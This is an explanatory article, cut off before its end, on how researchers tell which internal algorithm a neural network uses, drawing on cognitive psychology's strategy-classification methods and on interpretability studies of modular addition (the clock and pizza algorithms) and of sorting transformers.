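# Telling which algorithm a neural network uses when several give the same answers

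## What it means to reach the same answers by different procedures

A mathematical function maps inputs to answers. An algorithm is a procedure that computes a function through particular steps and intermediate quantities, and many algorithms can usually compute the same function. In ordinary software, the source code spells out the algorithm. Training a neural network instead adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network gives the right answers, and it produces no description of the procedure the weights carry out. Researchers who want such a description have to infer it from the network's answers and the numbers inside it. Cognitive psychologists have studied much the same problem in people for some seventy years.

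### One sum, three procedures

Three people can all get 12 for 7 + 5 in different ways. One knows the sum by heart, another counts up from 7, and the third adds 3 to 7 to make 10, then adds the remaining 2.

| Procedure | Values on the way to 12 | Number of steps | A likely slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored fact | none | one, whatever the numbers | 35, the stored answer to 7 × 5 |
| Counting on from 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | five, one for each unit of the second number | 11, from counting the 7 itself as the first step |
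| Going by way of 10 | 3 (the gap from 7 to 10), 2 (the rest of the 5), 10 | three | 10, from forgetting the rest |

An examiner who hears only "12" cannot tell these people apart, but might be able to by changing the sum to 7 + 9 and timing the answers, because counting on now takes nine steps and the other two procedures take no more than before. *Materials count*, a study of early addition, describes children using all of these procedures, along with a slower one in which they count out both numbers and then count the total. *TEMA and Dot Enumeration Profiles Predict Mental Addition Problem Solving Speed Longitudinally* adds that counting everything out takes longer than recalling the answer and leads to more errors.

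### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. AU Press' textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s chat program. ELIZA's replies convinced some people they were talking to a human, though the program only fitted their sentences into templates.

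In its full form, strong equivalence also requires the two systems to share an architecture, meaning the basic operations that make up the procedure. This was the hard part for psychologists, because nobody has a list of the mind's basic operations. In a neural network, we can see every multiplication and addition, but the difficulty that Pylyshyn called the level of aggregation remains. Millions of multiplications might make up the single step "fill up to 10", and the arithmetic doesn't show where that step begins or ends.

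The size of a step also affects what counts as the same algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other takes the remainder of a division in a single step. Any program that follows the first version also follows the second, but a program that finds the remainder in some other way follows only the second.

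Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, proposes testing for strong equivalence from the outside by looking at how the work grows with the input. In a computer that can fetch a symbol by its name, a lookup takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. On a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that keeps its symbols on one long tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the amount stored. The shape of this growth curve should match between strongly equivalent systems, but total time means little because it depends on the machine. Counting on and recall, for example, respond differently to a larger second number. Pylyshyn regards a matching curve as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Many sorting methods need about *n* log *n* steps for *n* items but differ in how they respond to the particular numbers in the list.

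Some psychologists have argued that behavior can never identify an algorithm. In reply, Pylyshyn draws a distinction that is useful well beyond psychology. A theory has to reproduce people's answers, whereas their response times and thoughts spoken aloud are signs of the process behind those answers. A model that simply printed "12, after 1.4 seconds" could fit the data perfectly without explaining anything about addition. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn also demands that researchers validate a proposed algorithm independently, because a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any set of observations after the fact.

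### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level is what physically carries them out. For 7 + 5, the computational level is addition, including its properties, such as that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Counting on from 7 is an answer at the algorithmic level. Fingers, neurons or network weights belong to the implementation level. Which of several procedures a network uses is a question about the algorithmic level.

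*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods of cognitive science by these levels and pairs each group with methods for studying language models. At the computational level, the paper starts from what training optimizes. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where the string's frequency ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. This gap is a striking effect of training, but it is little evidence of how GPT-4 counted.

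Ku and colleagues list reaction times, error patterns and similarity judgments as the tools psychologists use to study the algorithmic level. In one of their examples, models that take in images easily find an object with a unique feature, such as one red shape among green ones. When only a combination of features distinguishes the target, the models become less accurate as the number of objects grows. People in a hurry show the same pattern, which psychologists take as a sign that the system processes many objects at once and mixes up their features. The list for language models has systematic errors, similarity judgments and hidden associations, but not reaction times. Whether anything in a network can replace reaction times is an open question.

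Ku and colleagues classify methods that look inside the network under implementation, though they say that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, place the tracing of a network's internal circuits at the algorithmic level. Their placement suits the present question better. Measurements taken inside a network are facts about its implementation, but a candidate algorithm implies that certain quantities should appear there in a certain order.

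### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are most of the small networks that researchers train to study algorithms. A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each position separately. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

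The network carries one running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*, through all its layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so that later layers can use it. An *attention head* is one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. For each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to that point and adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

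After its final layer, the network converts the last vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities. After "7 + 5 =", a network that can add gives its highest logit to "12".

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe one by Bürger and colleagues, who ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model. They trained a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the true statements from the false. With some preprocessing, it correctly classified 94% of new statements from activations at layer 12. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model determines whether a statement is true by the middle of its processing.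 The result shows only that a classifier can recover whether the statement is true from the activations at that point.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds by way of 10 and trains a linear probe to read 10 − *a* from its activations, where *a* is the first number. Even if the probe reads this value perfectly, that doesn't show that the network adds this way. Whenever a linear probe can read *a*, another can read 10 − *a*, with the signs of the weights reversed and a constant added. A network that counts up from *a* or looks up the answer may well hold *a* in a linearly readable form too, in which case probing for 10 − *a* would also succeed. Ku and colleagues make the general point that finding a pattern in the activations cannot on its own establish that the pattern helps produce the behavior.

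To tell which algorithm a network uses, the researcher has to change something inside it. An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, replaces some activations in one run with the activations from the same place in a run on another input. Suppose the candidate algorithm is "add the first two numbers, then add the third". The network outputs 16 for 7 + 5 + 4 and 6 for 2 + 3 + 1. Under this algorithm, the second run computes 2 + 3 = 5 as an intermediate step. The researcher picks the place that seems to hold the sum of the first two numbers and copies the activations there from the second run into the first. If the network stores the sum there and uses it to compute the answer, it now adds 5 to 4 and outputs 9.

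Neither run gives 9 on its own, so a network that merely passed along a finished answer would not produce it. This kind of intervention can show that the network uses the sum, while a probe can show only that the sum is present. If the output stays at 16, the later steps may not depend on that place, even if a probe can read the sum there without error. But the network might also keep a second copy of the sum elsewhere, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the sum.

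### Where equal answers stop being equal

Algorithms that give the same answers on typical inputs can give different answers on longer, rarer or deliberately difficult ones. Tests mostly contain typical inputs, so they may not reveal these differences. Someone who only wants answers to ordinary questions may not need to know which algorithm the network uses.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a very small example. A network has to sort four points into two classes. The class depends on whether the coordinates *x* and *y* match, but a third coordinate, *z*, also separates the classes by some distance. If that distance is large, training produces a network that reads *z* directly, using two internal neurons. If it is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each point. Both networks classify all four points correctly, but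 they should give different answers for a new point whose *z* contradicts its *x* and *y*.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, varying only the random weights at the start of training. The trained networks sorted such lists perfectly. When the team removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted without a mistake, while the others got almost no list right. So the first group had been sorting with one attention layer and the second with both. Only the networks that used both layers could sort much longer lists than those in training.

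The one-layer procedure has trouble with numbers that are close together, and fails even on short lists of consecutive integers. Random lists of 16 numbers are rarely so tightly packed, so an ordinary test would miss the fault. Longer lists drawn from the same range are more crowded, and once a list is as long as the range, every gap is 1. But using more layers is not necessarily safer. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used both layers did worse on long lists. They had trouble when many values were close to the minimum, which also becomes common as lists grow.

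High test scores can almost completely hide that a network uses a procedure that fails on other kinds of input. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes transformers that learned to tell which points in a random graph of 20 points are connected. They were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or two tightly knit groups of ten, their accuracy fell to nearly zero, and extra layers did not help. A single wrong pair counts as failing the whole graph, but a procedure that traced connections would still have passed.

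Training data can determine which procedure a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves this for a one-layer transformer. When a trigger appears for the second time, the transformer must output the token that followed it the first time. If the distance between the two triggers varies enough in training, the transformer learns to find the earlier trigger and copy the next token. Otherwise it learns the position where the answer usually appears, and fails on unfamiliar inputs.

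The psychologists' kinds of evidence have counterparts for networks. Diagnostic items are inputs for which the candidate algorithms would lead to different observations. Error signatures are the wrong answers that a particular algorithm would produce. Latency proxies, such as the layer where the answer settles, stand in for processing time. Researchers can also examine the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In addition, they can look for internal signatures, which are the readings expected inside the network if it uses a particular algorithm, and intervene to test whether the output depends on them. Psychologists could seldom get either of these last two kinds of evidence.

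## When two descriptions count as two algorithms: the case of modular addition

Modular addition starts again at 0 when it reaches a limit *p*, much as the hours do on a clock. If *p* is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers can check every answer because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Since 2023, several groups have studied how these networks work, and they disagree about whether the networks use one algorithm or two. They disagree partly about what the networks do, and partly about how large a difference must be to count as a difference of algorithm, which was also the problem with Euclid's method.

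### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo *p* = 113. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it can answer new ones. They used the trained weights to work out a three-step procedure, which later researchers named the clock.

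1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, with a similar formula for the sine.
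3. It compares the new point with the point for each candidate answer *c*. The logit for *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so sums wrap around as modular addition requires. Step 2 is the hard one because it multiplies one input by another, which weighted sums alone can't do. Attention can, because it multiplies the content of one token by a weight that depends on another.

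The network ran this procedure at five frequencies at once and added up the logits. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the actual logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. These results are good evidence that the network works with angles at those frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it combines them.

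### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with *p* = 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention so that every token always got the same weight. Attention could then only add the two inputs together, but the networks still learned the task. Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure in these networks as follows.

1. The network places *a* and *b* on a circle, as in the clock.
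2. It averages the two points. The midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)). All pairs with the same modular sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so each answer gets its own pair of opposite slices of the disc.
3. It doubles the angle of the midpoint, using absolute values. For any angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. So subtracting the size of the midpoint's second coordinate from the size of its first gives roughly |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine.
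4. It compares the result with each *c*, as in the clock. The logit is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The only nonlinear operation here is the absolute value, which a network can easily compute with its MLP neurons. These neurons apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, and ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|.

### Why both give the right answer

The two logit formulas differ by the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. It contains no *c*, so for a given question it shrinks all the logits in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The factor comes from averaging two points on the circle, whose midpoint is near the edge when they are close together and near the center when they are on opposite sides.

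With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, the factor is 1 when *a* = *b* and about 0.027 when *a* − *b* = 29, where the numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. It never reaches 0, because no two whole numbers differ by exactly half of 59. So in exact arithmetic, even this one circle would always give the right answer.

The margins are tiny, though. In the clock, the correct logit exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos(2π/59), or about 0.0057. In the pizza, the margin falls to about 0.00015 when the numbers are 29 apart. Since step 3 is only approximate, its errors can easily make a wrong logit the highest.

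A trained network avoids the problem by using several frequencies. The main circles in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 29 apart, the factors at these frequencies are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the first and third circles still contribute when the second barely does. The cosines for different frequencies also peak together only at the correct answer, which increases the gap between its score and the others.

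Zhong and colleagues showed the effect by cutting a pizza network down to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong for certain values of *a* − *b*. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, and with six it was back to 100%. A clock network cut down to three circles still answered every question correctly.

### Measuring the difference

Because accuracy can't separate the two kinds of network, Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can be computed automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to a small change in the vector for *a* and to the same change in the vector for *b*. A pizza network adds the two vectors before doing anything else, so the responses should match. In a clock network, the effect of changing either vector depends on the other, so the responses should generally differ. The score was 99.37% for the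 typical pizza network and 33.36% for the typical clock network.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the logit of the correct answer depends on *a* − *b*. It is the spread of these logits among questions with the same *a* − *b*, divided by their spread among all questions. A low score means *a* − *b* explains most of the variation, as expected from the pizza's extra factor. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

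Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the pizza network's logits, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. For a single circle, each formula explains about 81% of the variance in the other (the exact value is close to 8/π²), so the clock formula would fit fairly well even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly. The 75% figure is therefore not partial support for the clock.

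Fitting formulas to the logits of a whole network can favor the wrong one. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with constant attention, which should have used the pizza algorithm. But the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits, and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to a second, weaker wave in the neurons, with twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term to the logits proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which supports the correct answer when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

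If a network that averages its inputs can match the clock formula at 98%, the 95% match that Nanda and colleagues measured for the original clock network does not show that their network multiplied its inputs.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with blends of constant and ordinary attention and found that the learned procedure changed rather sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the change came at a larger share. But architecture did not fully determine the procedure, since one very wide network with fully ordinary attention scored as a clear pizza on both measures. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those procedures for later study.

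### How the pizza network doubles an angle

The formula |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| uses two absolute values, whereas a real pizza network has hundreds of neurons. To confirm that the MLP doubles the angle, Zhong and colleagues had mostly checked its output for every input. Yip and colleagues object that a list of outputs explains nothing about how the MLP does this. They wanted a compressed account that someone could check against the weights without trying every input.

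They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own starting angle, or phase, φ. The neuron applies ReLU to a wave with phase φ, then passes the result to the logits through a wave with phase 2φ. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. Leaving out the factor for *a* − *b*, which is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, the area is

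∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the logit with the angle already doubled.

In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved, from the weights alone, that the error was no more than 48% to 70%. This bound is loose, but it covers all questions without running the network on any of them. In 100 of 151 trained networks, each neuron's input and output sides had the same main frequency. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

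This account details how a network carries out step 3 of the pizza algorithm, so the two descriptions are compatible. A network could carry out the same step with a different arrangement of neurons and still be using the pizza algorithm.

### One abstract procedure for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number below 91 that fits both results. The numbers that share a remainder form a *coset*.

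With *p* = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the response of a neuron that follows it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors that would allow an exact grouping like this, but a wave can still group its numbers approximately. At frequency 17, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbors on the circle, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and a little less to 14 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and a handful of frequencies together leave one candidate.

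They prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct logit a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of *p*. For *p* = 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct logit more than 0.4 ahead of every other. A single frequency gives a lead of 0.0057. The proof uses the clock's logits, which lack the pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't directly cover a pizza's weak pairs.

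McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency. Across a wide range of settings, they could replace neurons with idealized versions of these waves without losing accuracy, once they added waves in *a* + *b* for the later layers of transformers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *p*. With *p* = 66, the networks favored frequencies that produce exact cosets. The Chinese Remainder account predicts this preference, but a bare "adds angles" account doesn't.

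McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the cosets are not a separate finding once they have shown that the neurons follow waves. The account still rules out some alternatives, such as a stored table of answers, and it would be wrong for a network that needed many frequencies. One-layer MLPs that receive the numbers without a learned embedding do use all of the roughly *p*/2 available frequencies. But the account doesn't distinguish a network that multiplies its inputs from one that averages them.

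McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbors of a point before moving further out. Programmers can store the list of waiting points in different ways and still be using breadth-first search. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their procedure at Marr's computational level. That seems too high, because a table of answers solves the same problem without any frequencies. The procedure is better called a coarse description at the algorithmic level.

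### Does the clock exist?

Up to this point, both sides could be right. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also claim that trained networks never really use the clock, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues.

They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined the input to the MLP neurons of one frequency. The 3,481 questions should form a ring, with each question's position determined by *a* + *b* alone, if attention had already added the angles, and a filled disc if attention had only averaged the points. Both networks produced the disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The neurons in both were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

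Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's ring cannot arise under certain conditions, one of which is that each neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. A clock's neurons would receive products of the two waves, so this condition already excludes the clock. The argument therefore depends on the measurements.

The two kinds of network still differ somewhat in those measurements. Their scores on Zhong and colleagues' measures overlapped, so neither measure could sort every network correctly, but the distributions were clearly different, especially for gradient symmetricity. In networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also received a wave in *a* + *b*, which requires the multiplication that defines the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. The most plausible reading is that both kinds of network mostly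 average, and that those with ordinary attention also do some multiplying. If so, Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference, but one of degree.

None of this undermines what Nanda and colleagues found. They detected the sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) after the MLP, where a network that uses the pizza algorithm has them too. The dispute is about what the network has computed before the MLP.

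### Choosing a grain

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found ReLU networks whose input weights follow square waves, jumping between a high and a low value, where earlier work had reported smooth cosines. The phases still added up as they do in networks with smooth waves. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the training method so that the learning signal was equally strong for every neuron. This raised the effective number of neurons contributing to the computation from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the network still added angles at certain frequencies. Networks that spread the computation across more neurons were more robust to losing some of them, while networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

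Networks can differ in ways that matter in practice and still use the same algorithm. If an algorithm is a procedure with particular intermediate quantities, the networks that Sager and colleagues compared all use the same one, because they compute the same waves with different numbers of neurons. The clock and the pizza are different algorithms by this standard, because only the pizza computes a midpoint. They count as one algorithm in the Chinese Remainder account only because it doesn't specify whether a network computes that midpoint.

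The choice of mathematical tools can also make one algorithm look like two. Networks that learned to multiply modulo *p* seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested an algorithm very different from the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this happened because researchers looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

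| Question about the network | Candidates | An observation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use a few frequencies at all? | Stored answers, or the approximate Chinese Remainder procedure | Whether removing those few frequencies ruins its answers |
| How does it combine the inputs at each frequency? | Clock or pizza | A ring or a disc at the input to the MLP |
| What shape are its waves? | Cosines or square waves | The input weights of single neurons |
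| How many neurons share the work? | Few or many | Accuracy after deleting neurons at random |

"This network uses the clock algorithm" could answer either the first question or the second, and each requires different evidence. Finding five frequencies that the network depends on is enough to show that it doesn't simply store answers. To show that it multiplies its inputs, a researcher has to look at what enters the MLP, or isolate one frequency and check whether the correct logit changes with *a* − *b*. Researchers can test a claim about "the algorithm" only if they state how much detail it covers and which observations would count against it.

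## Diagnostic items: inputs on which the candidates disagree

The simplest diagnostic items are inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers. No such inputs exist for the clock and pizza algorithms, but they exist for many other tasks. Psychologists have long been finding such inputs, and sometimes drawing wrong conclusions from them. Much of this work used a children's puzzle about a balance scale.

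### Rules for a balance scale

A child looks at a beam with weights on both sides and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the center, then compare the products. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe four rules that the psychologist Robert Siegler thought children might use:

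- Rule I: compare only the number of weights.
- Rule II: do the same, but compare the distances if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: consider both weight and distance, and guess if they point to different sides.
- Rule IV: compare the products.

Siegler also sorted the puzzles into six types. In the conflict types, one side has more weight and the other has more distance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce.

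| Item type | Example (left against right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at distance 2, 3 at distance 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at distance 2, 3 at distance 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at distance 4, 3 at distance 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, more weight wins | 4 at distance 2, 2 at distance 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
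| Conflict, more distance wins | 3 at distance 2, 2 at distance 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam stays level | 4 at distance 2, 2 at distance 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

In Siegler's rule assessment method, the researcher works out which answers each rule would give and assigns the child to the rule that matches best, allowing for a few slips. A total score can't distinguish Rule II from Rule III, because both produce 67% correct answers on average when there are equal numbers of all six problem types. But their patterns of answers are very different. A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at the conflict items where the side with more weight goes down, because Rule II gives the right answer there for the wrong reason.

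Later researchers proposed that some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Two items are enough to distinguish this rule from Rules I and IV.

| Rule | Item A: 3 at distance 2 against 2 at distance 4 | Item B: 5 at distance 1 against 2 at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 3 against 2: left | 5 against 2: left |
| Weight plus distance | 5 against 6: right | 6 against 5: left |
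| Weight times distance | 6 against 8: right | 5 against 6: right |

Both items are needed to distinguish the candidates. Adding and multiplying give the same answer to item A, while adding and looking only at weight give the same answer to item B.

However, a child who looked only at distance would answer "right" to both items in the pair, and an examiner considering only these three rules would wrongly conclude that the child could multiply. Another item, with 4 weights at distance 2 on the left and 2 weights at distance 3 on the right, would reveal the mistake. The beam tips left, because 8 is more than 6, but a child who looked only at distance would answer "right".

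### Strategies missing from the list

Some children rely mainly on distance, but rule assessment missed them because it can only find rules that the researcher has listed. Latent class analysis starts from the answers instead. It assumes the children belong to a number of groups, and estimates each group's size and how likely its members are to give each answer to each item. The researcher compares the groups with known rules only afterwards.

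Hofman and colleagues applied this method to 779 children and teenagers who had taken a paper test. Nine groups fitted the answers best. Three matched Rules I, II and IV, and a fourth matched the addition rule. A fifth went mainly by distance, and a sixth expected the side with the smaller distance to go down. The other three followed no clear rule. Rule III did not appear as a distinct group. Van der Graaf (2020), in *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding*, notes that other studies, too, often find the addition rule instead of Rule III.

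The groups were much less clear among children who played the same puzzle as an online game, with a 20-second limit, feedback and rewards. Hofman and colleagues found four groups there, none of which clearly matched Rule I, II or IV. These children also did better when the two products were further apart, even among items of the same type. A strict rule doesn't predict this, because it gives the same kind of answer to every item of a type. The game may have changed how the children solved the puzzles, but these children were also younger on average, and most had practiced a lot.

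A test can also hide a strategy by limiting the answers it allows. In *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam*, Filion and Sirois (2021) asked 40 children to predict the movement of each arm of the beam separately. Nine of the twenty children aged four and five predicted impossible movements, such as both arms going down. The usual three choices (left down, right down or balanced) would have forced these children to give a possible answer, and rule assessment would have matched their answers to some rule.

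### What one answer is worth

People make slips, so a single answer can't rule out a strategy for certain. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, explains a method by the psychologists Bröder and Schiffer that takes slips into account. It assumes that a person follows one strategy throughout and departs from it at a constant rate ε. If *k* of the person's *n* answers agree with the strategy, and each item has two possible answers, the probability of getting exactly those answers is

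(1 − ε)^*k* × ε^(*n* − *k*).

This probability is the strategy's likelihood. (Glöckner's formula also includes a factor for the orders in which the answers could have come, but that factor is the same for every strategy.) The researcher estimates ε for each strategy as the share of answers that disagree with it, then picks the strategy with the highest likelihood.

Suppose the error rate is 10%. If two strategies predict different answers to an item, the person's answer has probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, so it counts 9 to 1 in favor of the first. Three such answers that agree with the same strategy count 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, in its favor. An item on which both strategies predict the same answer counts 1 to 1, so adding more of these items provides no evidence for either strategy. If one strategy is to guess, each answer that agrees with the other counts only 0.9 to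 0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

When every strategy makes a definite prediction for every item, the strategy that matches the most answers also has the highest likelihood, so counting matches is enough. Counting is unfair when a strategy predicts guessing on some items, as Rule III does. The formula accounts for this by setting the error rate on those items to one half.

### Choosing the items

Only disagreements help distinguish the candidates, so the choice of items matters. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) gives a procedure for choosing them. The researcher writes down what each strategy predicts for each possible item, including response times and confidence if the strategies predict those. Each prediction becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each kind of measurement. The best items are those whose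 points lie furthest apart, averaged over all pairs of strategies. The researcher then checks that every pair has at least one chosen item that separates it well, because the average can be high even when no item separates a particular pair.

In simulations, Jekel and colleagues identified strategies most reliably with items chosen in this way, and next most reliably with randomly sampled items. The gap narrowed when they added response times and confidence, so a second kind of measurement can partly make up for poorly chosen items.

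Poor items have weakened published research. Jekel and colleagues describe a study that introduced the priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, and compared it with established theories. The heuristic made the same prediction as one of those theories on 89% of the gambles. Its performance dropped sharply when other researchers used more gambles on which the two disagreed.

A computer can also construct diagnostic items from scratch. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes doing this for networks that serve as models of human vision, by adjusting an image until two networks classify it differently and then showing the image to people. The image needs no correct label, because only the disagreement matters. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) directly compares such items with ordinary ones, using people's judgments of how different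 pairs of faces looked and six networks' predictions of those judgments. No network was clearly best on randomly sampled pairs, but one was on pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, and a second set of such pairs confirmed the result.

### A winner that fits badly

Comparing strategies always produces a winner, even if all of them are wrong. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, showed how badly misleading this can be. They simulated people who used four yes-or-no clues to choose between two options, such as which of two cities is larger. The method compared three strategies: weigh the clues by their reliability and add them up, count the clues favoring each option, or follow the most reliable clue on which the options differ. When the simulated people used one of these strategies, the method identified it at least 97.9%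 of the time.

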